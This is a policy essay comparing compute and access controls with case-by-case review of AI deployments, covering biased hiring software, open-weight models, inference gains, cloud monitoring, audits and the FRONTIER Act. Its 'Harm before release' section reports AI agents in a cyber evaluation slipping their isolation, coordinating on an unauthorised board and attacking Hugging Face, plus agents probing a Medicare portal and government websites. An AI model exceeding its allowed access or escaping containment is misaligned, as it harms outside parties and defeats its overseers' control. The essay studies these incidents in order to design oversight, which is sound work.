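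Some very harmful systems have needed very little computing power. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to decide who had been overpaid benefits. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so people with irregular work seemed to have earned money in weeks when they had earned none. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Limits on computing power would not have stopped the scheme, because a spreadsheet could have done the arithmetic, and any identity check would have approved the government as a user.

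Medical tools can do harm for reasons nobody would notice from outside. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on software that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with health records, which a chip seller or cloud company would have no reason to hold.

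### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued the software company Workday over its hiring software. Employers use the software to collect job applications and can also use it to assess them. A feature called Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Another feature, Spotlight, also measures how well an application fits a job, and a third, Fetch, searches past applicants for people to suggest to recruiters.

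Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer turned him down, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Four other people over 40 say they sent hundreds of applications and almost never got an interview. The plaintiffs allege that the software learns from employers' past choices and repeats their biases. Workday calls the claims false. It says its technology looks only at qualifications and its tools don't make hiring decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

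Judge Rita Lin has ruled on what the plaintiffs may argue, but not on whether they are right. In 2024 she found it plausible that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which could make Workday liable as their agent, as the law firm Akin Gump explains. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, and the plaintiffs now rely mainly on "disparate impact", meaning that a practice unjustifiably disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it.

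In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. At that stage a judge asks little more than whether the allegations are plausible. In March 2026 Lin ruled that the federal law on age discrimination protects job applicants, according to HR Dive, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately. In June she allowed claims under California law, even from people who had applied for jobs in other states, because the plaintiffs say that Workday designs and runs its tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law Workday's liability for its own conduct doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable.

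In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked for class status, which would let them sue on behalf of a much larger group. Some press reports say the court has already approved a class action, but Lin has not ruled on the request. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, the plaintiffs' expert found that the gap in rejections between Black applicants and others was more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and the gap for women was more than 15.

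Those numbers make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how large the gaps are. Suppose a million people applied, half from each of two groups, and employers rejected about 90% overall. A gap of 18 standard deviations would then mean a difference in rejection rates of only about 1.1 percentage points. Among 10,000 applicants, it would mean about 11 points. Even the smaller difference would mean more than 5,000 extra rejections in the group with the higher rate, and a review of a few hundred applications would probably miss it.

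On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse class status and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on what caused the gaps. The plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. That weakens their personal stories as evidence against the software but doesn't clear it, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected everywhere they applied. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

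The lawsuit has also shown how hard it is to learn from outside whether a tool is fair. Workday says it tests its products rigorously, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that it did not have to give the plaintiffs the data from its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood list her reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*: Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were done for legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday could hardly have relied on the last reason if the law had required it to submit such tests for review. The plaintiffs also failed to get applicants' data from Workday, and some of the organisations they had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday for it.

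Defenders of perimeter controls can fairly reply that nobody designed chip rules to prevent unfair hiring, which discrimination law already forbids. Mobley's case gives them some support, since a vendor that never met the applicants may be liable for its software. But the law will seldom catch a careless vendor quickly. Four years after Mobley sued, the court will only be deciding who may sue together. Insurance Journal reports that few such lawsuits have been filed, which experts attribute to their complexity and to applicants not knowing that an employer used AI.

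A better reply comes from Workday's own defence, which is that two different companies built the three features and each employer decides which to switch on and how to set them up. If the results depend on those settings, one review of Workday's software would reveal little, and someone would have to look at hundreds of employers. But a single review of the vendor could protect applicants to all of them if the plaintiffs are right that the software works in much the same way everywhere. Lin has to decide a similar question about the lawsuit, and her answer may suggest how expensive it would be to review hiring tools.

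### Models that need no account

People can find and sue Workday, but someone who downloads an open-weight model may leave no record with anyone, and needs no account that a developer could refuse or close. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often retrain it to comply. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it is running, finds that such retraining removes the controls inside a model, although controls on a platform that hosts it can survive.

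Some models can be misused without anyone removing their safeguards. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not block attempts to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

The main reassurance is that the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index. In May 2026 it reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so open models do not seem to be catching up.

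Open-weight models do seem to be catching up with closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The later test of Kimi K3 is more reassuring, because although the model beat GLM-5.2, it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

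All these lags are measured from the closed model's release, so they indicate how long defenders have after that. If a lag of 4 to 7 months applied to GPT-6 Astra, counting from the start of its rollout in September 2026, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear between early January and early April 2027. The lag could be longer, because developers can tune their models to do well on well-known public tests, which makes the models look closer to the frontier than they are.

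The best open-weight models are also too large for an ordinary computer. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, or 16 top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. But it would fit on one server with eight H100s, about 1% of the number of chips that triggers the remote-access rule.

Smaller models lag behind the best ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this lag at 6 to 12 months for the best models that could run on a single gaming card costing less than $2,500. The estimate is more than a year old, but if it still roughly holds, people will be able to run something like today's frontier models at home by late 2027. Ansari leaves such local use out of his ratings of governance methods and treats it as a gap in their coverage.

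Supporters of perimeter controls think even a short lag is worth having because it gives hospitals and others time to fix their software. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the narrowing gap gives defenders less time, which is a reason to use those months well rather than give up on them. Chip controls may also lengthen the lag, because companies that release open-weight models need chips to train them.

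Large-scale misuse also still takes a lot of hardware. If a gaming card generates 50 tokens a second, it produces about 4.3 million a day. If each attempt to break into a network takes 50,000 tokens, that is enough for about 86 attempts a day. This might be enough to get into one badly defended company, but a group that wanted to attack thousands at once would need far more chips. If it rented them, the cloud company could monitor how it used them.

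Both replies are sound, but they show only that perimeter controls delay some attacks and reduce their scale, not that the controls can replace review. The controls may achieve very little against a single attacker who has one target and time to wait.

But review currently does little better. A review before release is the last chance to stop an open-weight model, but the US framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, and American officials couldn't make a Chinese developer submit one anyway. Banning open-weight models would also sacrifice their benefits. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt them to their needs and collaborate on them more easily. A government that dropped its present review would lose almost no protection against these harms, but only because that review covers so little.

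### Getting more out of a finished model

A compute threshold relies on the idea that the computing power used to train a model largely determines what it can do. Goemans and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is becoming less true. They describe "non-model gains", improvements in what an AI system can do that don't come from a better underlying model.

Inference gain comes from letting a model do more work on each problem. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 5% of its attempts and can test each one. In 50 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

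1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Real attempts by the same model are not independent, so the gain is usually smaller, and a model that can't solve a problem at all gains nothing from trying again. But the effect can be large. Goemans and colleagues cite a model with 4 billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by combining its attempts in a new way. In another example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

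Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, which engineers call scaffolding. They may give it tools, write elaborate instructions or have several copies work together. Google's Big Sleep, a language model connected to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a flaw that the software's makers didn't know about. Once someone develops a good scaffold, others can copy it at almost no cost.

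Asset gain comes from adding something few people have, such as classified data on software flaws or unpublished data on pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Outsiders can't easily estimate the effect of secret data, but few organisations hold any, so fewer people could misuse it.

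Ansari finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the US reporting rule that President Trump revoked placed any duty on inference. He suggests that if a task needs a model trained with 10^26 operations to answer in one pass, a model trained with only 10^24 might manage it by trying repeatedly and reasoning at length. The smaller model would be below both the EU's threshold and the American ones. He also lists three other ways that earlier researchers identified to get under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model.

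Goemans and colleagues aim their argument at model review rather than chip or account controls. Before a model's release, testers can try only the scaffolds they know and as much inference as their budget allows, and users may find better scaffolds a month later. This problem affects both perimeter controls and case-by-case review. A training threshold misses the new capability completely, but a review of a use could find it because the reviewer would examine the whole system, including its tools.

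The underlying model may still limit what people can build on it. Goemans and colleagues concede that the best-known examples, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If so, controlling access to those models still prevents the worst uses, and a developer can monitor what customers do with its model regardless of their scaffolding. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level even if few have access to the most capable systems. If both points are true, account controls should work reasonably well at the frontier and steadily worse below it.

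Goemans and colleagues propose that companies whose systems are much more capable than the underlying model should do some of the testing themselves. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and a model developer has an interest in other companies sharing the responsibility. But they don't propose replacing model testing, and a company that builds a powerful hacking agent knows more about it than the developer whose model it uses. Most companies that build on frontier models add nothing dangerous, so the difficulty is finding the few that do.

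### What a cloud company might notice

If inference can make a model more dangerous, a cloud company might notice people using a lot of inference. Goemans and colleagues consider three signals.

| Signal | What the cloud company does | Where it could help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Verifies who is renting | Customers with no plausible reason for risky work | Critics say this conflicts with privacy rules |
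| Content flags | Scans some requests automatically and keeps logs only of likely misuse | Models that the cloud company hosts itself | Customers who rent bare chips or encrypt their work |
| Compute spikes | Looks for unusual rises in inference | Misuse that takes many attempts, such as searching for software flaws | The rise may be too small to notice |

Looking for spikes in computing use would, on its own, reveal only large operations. Fifty attempts at one exploit, at 50,000 tokens each, would take 2.5 million tokens. A data centre with 758 H100s can generate about 70 billion tokens a day, so this would be less than 0.004% of its daily output. With attempts of the same length, a group that made 1,000 attempts on each of 10,000 programs would need 500 billion tokens. That would occupy the whole data centre for about a week, and somebody would probably question it.

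The signals work better together. If a florist's account suddenly used a thousand times its normal inference and a filter found exploit code in its requests, a cloud company would have good grounds to read some of the logs. If a security firm with a verified identity did the same, the company might reasonably leave it alone. Goemans and colleagues think this combination looks most promising, but they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially practical. They say nobody has studied the question in depth.

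Ansari is more optimistic about the technology. He rates 20 methods of monitoring, checking and limiting AI while it runs, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. His top rating means that the technology exists, not that it would satisfy a regulator. The ratings are largely his own judgement, although a second rater scored seven of the methods, agreeing with him on five and differing by one step on the other two.

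Ansari's results also depend on who is trying to get around the controls. The methods can work if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill, but none is adequate if the company has the resources of a state and wants to deceive the regulator. Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training, because inference involves a huge number of small requests, many written by software.

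### Harm before release

A developer that tests its own model has already passed every perimeter check, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to use a model it built.

Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

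A month earlier, in June, an AI agent run by its developer gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press.

A better chip rule or identity check would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Combining cloud signals might even have made the attack easier to overlook. A filter could have flagged the agents' requests as hacking, and a monitor could have flagged their volume, but the customer was a well-known developer running a cyber evaluation, a legitimate purpose that would persuade a cloud company not to look further.

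Review before public release would also have come too late. The developer has usually been testing a model for some time before the voluntary US review begins, and the Hugging Face agents did their damage during a test. A developer may also use a model internally for months, to write code or help train the next model, without planning to release it. These incidents are therefore evidence against both approaches, and a government that dropped release reviews would be no less protected against a repeat of the July attack.

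Some laws do cover internal use. Ansari cites research concluding that the EU's AI Act applies to systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but says nobody has worked out what the Act's duties mean while a model is running. California requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials might have learned from such a summary that OpenAI was running cyber evaluations with large numbers of agents, but they would have been much less likely to learn that the agents could reach one another and the outside world.

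Defenders of perimeter controls could answer that the controls should extend to the developers themselves. There are only a few frontier developers, so a government could require all of them to cut dangerous tests off from the internet, record what their agents do and stop a test if an agent gets out. The rule would cover every test without an official having to judge each one. It might have prevented the July attack, or at least let OpenAI find its agents before Hugging Face did.

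But OpenAI already believed that its agents were isolated, so a rule requiring isolation would have changed little unless someone had checked whether the barriers worked, ideally by trying to get through them before the test began. That person would have to examine the particular system in its setting and repeat the check whenever the developer changed the setup, which a busy laboratory could do far more often than it releases a model.

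## What lies between reviewing every deployment and reviewing none?

No government has the staff to check every test at every AI laboratory, let alone every refund system and hiring tool. But a government could still examine some of them, and it has several ways to choose which.

### Reviewing only the riskier systems

A government can sort deployments by risk and review only those above a certain tier. This works well if the sorting places most of the dangerous deployments in the group that gets reviewed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 deployments are dangerous and that reviewers stop half of the dangerous ones they see. Reviewing everything would stop 50. Reviewing only a top tier of 150, which included 85 of the dangerous deployments, would stop about 42, with 85% less work and 15% less protection. If the top tier included only 40 of the dangerous deployments, reviewers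 would stop 20.

Reasonable people can classify the same system differently. The bank's disputes system would fall in the top tier of the OCC's framework for bank examiners because it makes payments on its own, but it probably wouldn't count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

Lawmakers can also remove the duties attached to a tier. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to assess the effects. In May 2026, weeks before those duties were due to start, the governor signed a replacement based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as saying the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". A rejected tenant can learn from a notice that software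 was involved, but someone has to test the software to find out whether it ranked her fairly.

### One approval for many changes

Reviewers can also save work by approving a set of future changes along with the original system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices, under a power that Congress confirmed in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking for approval again.

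The FDA has illustrated the idea with software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm if they become unstable. The manufacturer could retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided its tests showed that it still caught real emergencies. Claiming that the software could predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead would require a new review, because doctors would then be using it for a different purpose.

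A similar plan could let our bank raise its refund limit from $50 to $500 in steps. Before each step, the bank would run the system on 1,000 old disputes and check that it refused no more than 2% of valid claims, including claims from people who write poor English. An examiner would approve the test once instead of approving each new limit. The EU's conformity assessment also allows for changes the provider planned in advance.

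Unlike most device manufacturers, the bank relies on a model that another company can change. The bank could ask the developer to keep the old version running, or it could repeat the whole test whenever the model changed, but it couldn't describe a model that didn't exist yet. Small changes can also add up. If each one is allowed to raise the error rate by half a percentage point, ten could raise it by five points. The plan should therefore compare each new version with the one the examiner approved, not with the previous version.

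### Auditing the company

A frontier developer may release a new model every few weeks, while its security, testing staff and decision-making change more slowly. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for rules that apply to the companies that spend most on AI development, rather than to particular models or uses. A threshold for models can go out of date as training methods change, and rules for each use would burden many small businesses. Some dangers also come from how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its model weights or what it lets its systems do before release. An audit of the company could cover those dangers, which a review of a finished model would mostly miss.

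The main objection is that a company with good procedures can still deploy an unsafe system. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work. That evening the well blew out, and 11 people died. The safety record was genuine, but it was little evidence of whether the crew had sealed this well properly. Boeing was also an experienced manufacturer with a good record before the 737 MAX crashes.

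An auditor can reduce this problem by examining some individual systems. If a company has 100 deployments and one is dangerous, an auditor who examines ten at random has a 90% chance of missing it. An auditor who reads only the company's policies will miss it unless the policies are at fault. So a useful company audit still requires some case-by-case review, and the public has to rely on the auditor to choose the right cases.

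Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of three US state laws on frontier developers that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Like the California and New York laws, it also covers transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection. IAPP reports that the three states cap a developer's liability at between $1 million and $3 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

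Two California bills would encourage or supervise audits without requiring companies to have them. In the version of SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certificate would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or property damage, so certification would appeal mainly to developers that worried about being sued. A lenient certifier could approve an unsafe product and also make it harder for the victims to win in court.

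The 2025 version of AB 1405, a bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to enrol with the state before auditing AI systems. The state would publish their names and let people report misconduct. That would make it easier to find an honest auditor, but developers could still choose not to be audited.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, combines a compute threshold with company audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains how a developer's duties would grow with its size.

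The lightest duties would apply to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. By the time they deployed a new model, they would also have to publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and risks.

A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. It would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo an independent audit every year.

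The strictest rules would apply to "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending. Each would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" with access to its unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. DLA Piper reports that a June draft would have required verifiers to audit developers every six months.

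If a verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Officials running the voluntary US review cannot issue such orders.

The bill defines a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. The incident also has to involve certain kinds of event, such as a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected 700,000 people wouldn't qualify. The bill leaves states free to regulate how businesses use AI, so they could still require reviews of such a tool.

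### Checking promises or checking safety

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the annual audit of a large developer would certify only that the company was following its own framework. The quality of the framework would get close attention only at the very large developers.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't come only from an impossible standard.

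Much of the trouble was vague wording. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and an auditor can't easily show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored what the companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. The FRONTIER Act would help a little by giving the under secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

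### The November revision

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The most discussed change concerns state laws. The July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the Illinois law as one of the laws the bill was aimed at. The revision would instead use "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast.

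Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting. It would require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build further AI largely without people) and let auditors examine it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when Lau and colleagues wrote at the start of December.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. It has been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The revised text had still not been published on 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control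 both chambers, but divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law in doubt, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The argument over state laws is partly about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, wants one standard for all 50 states and says that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Alan Butler of EPIC thinks Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Both spoke at a 1 December panel, which Keith (2026) covers in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Schruers has a point about the expense in general, but his concern about small businesses does not apply to developers that train models with 10^26 operations, since they are not small.

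A floor would also lead to disputes over which laws exceed it. Illinois requires an outside audit but caps liability at a few million dollars. The July bill requires an audit only of large developers but allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A court could reasonably find either law more protective.

Other critics accept the bill's general approach but want it to do more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July version gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Once a verifier is sure enough to call a risk imminent, 72 hours may be too long.

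### Who pays the auditor

Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator on the same panel, said his state was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Fathom's answer is to license competing verifiers and revoke the licence of any whose work proves bad. The threat should make verifiers more careful, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might work for years before anyone had grounds to revoke its licence. Until then, companies could prefer it to its stricter competitors.

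An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For some of the factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

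AI audits could also use random assignment and a central fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder because catastrophic risk, unlike the concentration of soot in smoke, has no agreed measure. Schruers said that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures, and suggested starting from the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

### Evaluators inside the company

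A developer can change a great deal between annual audits. An embedded evaluator works at the company, attends meetings, watches tests and can ask questions before somebody makes a mistake. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant, and normally moves them on within seven years so that they don't get too close to the staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has long kept resident examiners at the largest banks.

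Embedding evaluators in AI companies would be most useful for preventing harm before a model's release. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could have checked the barriers around its agents before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, without an official first receiving an application. But the evaluator would have needed to know about the test in advance and have the authority to delay it if the barriers failed the check.

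The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would come close to this, since they could see records at any time. They couldn't stop a test themselves and could only refer an imminent danger to the government. An evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic would learn very little about the letting agency that ranks tenants, because the agency's tool is two companies away from the lab.

### Inspecting a random few

Random inspection relies on companies not knowing which deployments officials will examine. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a small chance of a large fine can deter people as effectively as a large chance of a small one.

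Suppose that a company would gain $2 million by skipping a required safety test. The fine is $50 million, and an inspector who examines the deployment finds the breach half the time. (These numbers are invented.) If officials inspect a share s of all deployments, chosen at random, the company's expected fine is

s × 0.5 × $50 million = s × $25 million

This equals the $2 million gain when s is 8%. If officials inspect slightly more than 8% of deployments, breaking the rule loses money on average, and they can leave more than 90% uninspected.

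The result depends heavily on the size of the fine. The three state laws cap fines at $3 million or less. With a $3 million maximum, the expected fine would be only $1.5 million even if officials inspected every deployment, so a company would still gain by skipping the test. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the fine for a 50-day breach could be $50 million.

The calculation also fails for a company that can't pay. If a start-up has only $5 million, that is the most it can lose, and officials would have to inspect 80% of deployments to deter it. If it has less than $4 million, even inspecting every deployment wouldn't deter it. A government could require such companies to buy insurance, and the insurer might then want to do its own review of the system.

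A fine also doesn't deter a company that doesn't know it is doing anything wrong. The letting agency hasn't weighed the risk of a fine for its unfair ranking, because it thinks the ranking is fair. A large fine might persuade it to test the tool, but only for faults it had thought of. Inspectors would have to find the rest themselves. They would review 8% of deployments and find half of the faults there, or 4% of the total. Reviewing every deployment equally well would find 50%.

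A fine comes too late when the harm is irreversible. If one deployment in 10,000 could cause a disaster and the fine doesn't deter its owner, inspectors have a 96% chance of missing it. Collecting $50 million afterwards wouldn't bring back the dead or recall an open-weight model. Inspectors would have to examine every deployment capable of irreversible harm before its release.

Random inspection is the only option that lets officials estimate how many breaches they are missing. If inspectors examined 300 randomly chosen deployments and found no breaches, officials could be about 95% confident that inspections would find a breach in fewer than 1% of all deployments. Since inspectors miss half of the breaches, the true rate could be nearly 2%. A government that had dropped review could use such figures to decide whether to bring it back. To draw the sample, it would need a complete list of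 deployments, which a registry might provide.

### Waiting for a signal

Officials could examine a deployment only when the controls on computing power or model access turn up something suspicious. Suppose a cloud company has 5,000 large customers, and one month 2% of them suddenly use far more compute. The company would ask those 100 customers why. If 90 had a good explanation, such as a product launch, officials would have 10 cases to examine. In each case, they would look at what the customer was running, which tools the system had and what it was for, and they could ask the cloud company to suspend the work during the review.

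This uses reviewers' time well if the danger requires a lot of computing. It also limits the intrusion on privacy, because nobody reads a customer's data until there is a reason to. But the government would still have to keep reviewers with the skills to examine a system at short notice.

Many harms produce no such signal. One H100 chip can read about 12 job applications a second, so an employer that went from screening 500 applicants to 5,000 would use about six more minutes of chip time. Incident reports in a registry could trigger a review of the hiring tool, but only after it had rejected enough people for somebody to suspect a problem. Even when compute use rises very sharply, the customer may finish the work before anyone asks about it.

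### The options compared

A government can combine these approaches. An examiner could review the bank's disputes system before launch because it can move money, approve a plan for raising the refund limit, and later inspect the system at random. The perimeter would contribute something different to each step.

| Option | What is still examined individually | Who examines it | What the perimeter contributes | What is lost |
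|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review above a risk tier | Every system in the top tier | Officials, outside assessors or the provider | Compute thresholds can help sort models, but not uses | Dangerous systems sorted into a lower tier |
| One approval for a class of changes | The original system, the plan, and any change outside it | A regulator first, then the company | Notice that a rented model has changed, if the developer gives it | A regulator's view of each change, and perhaps of many small ones adding up |
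| Recurring company audits | Only the systems the auditor samples | A private auditor or licensed verifier | Compute and spending thresholds identify the companies | Unsafe deployments by sound companies, and most customers' systems |
| Embedded evaluators | Tests and models the evaluator chooses | An outsider working at the developer | Compute records can point to projects the evaluator hasn't heard about | Some independence, and sight of what customers build |
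| Random inspection | A small sample, usually after release | Government inspectors | Registries and account records supply the list to sample from | Most unintended harm, irreversible harm, and deterrence of companies that can't pay |
| Review after a signal | Deployments that look unusual | Officials, after the cloud company's first questions | The signal itself, and the means to suspend the work | Harm that uses little compute or happens before anyone asks |
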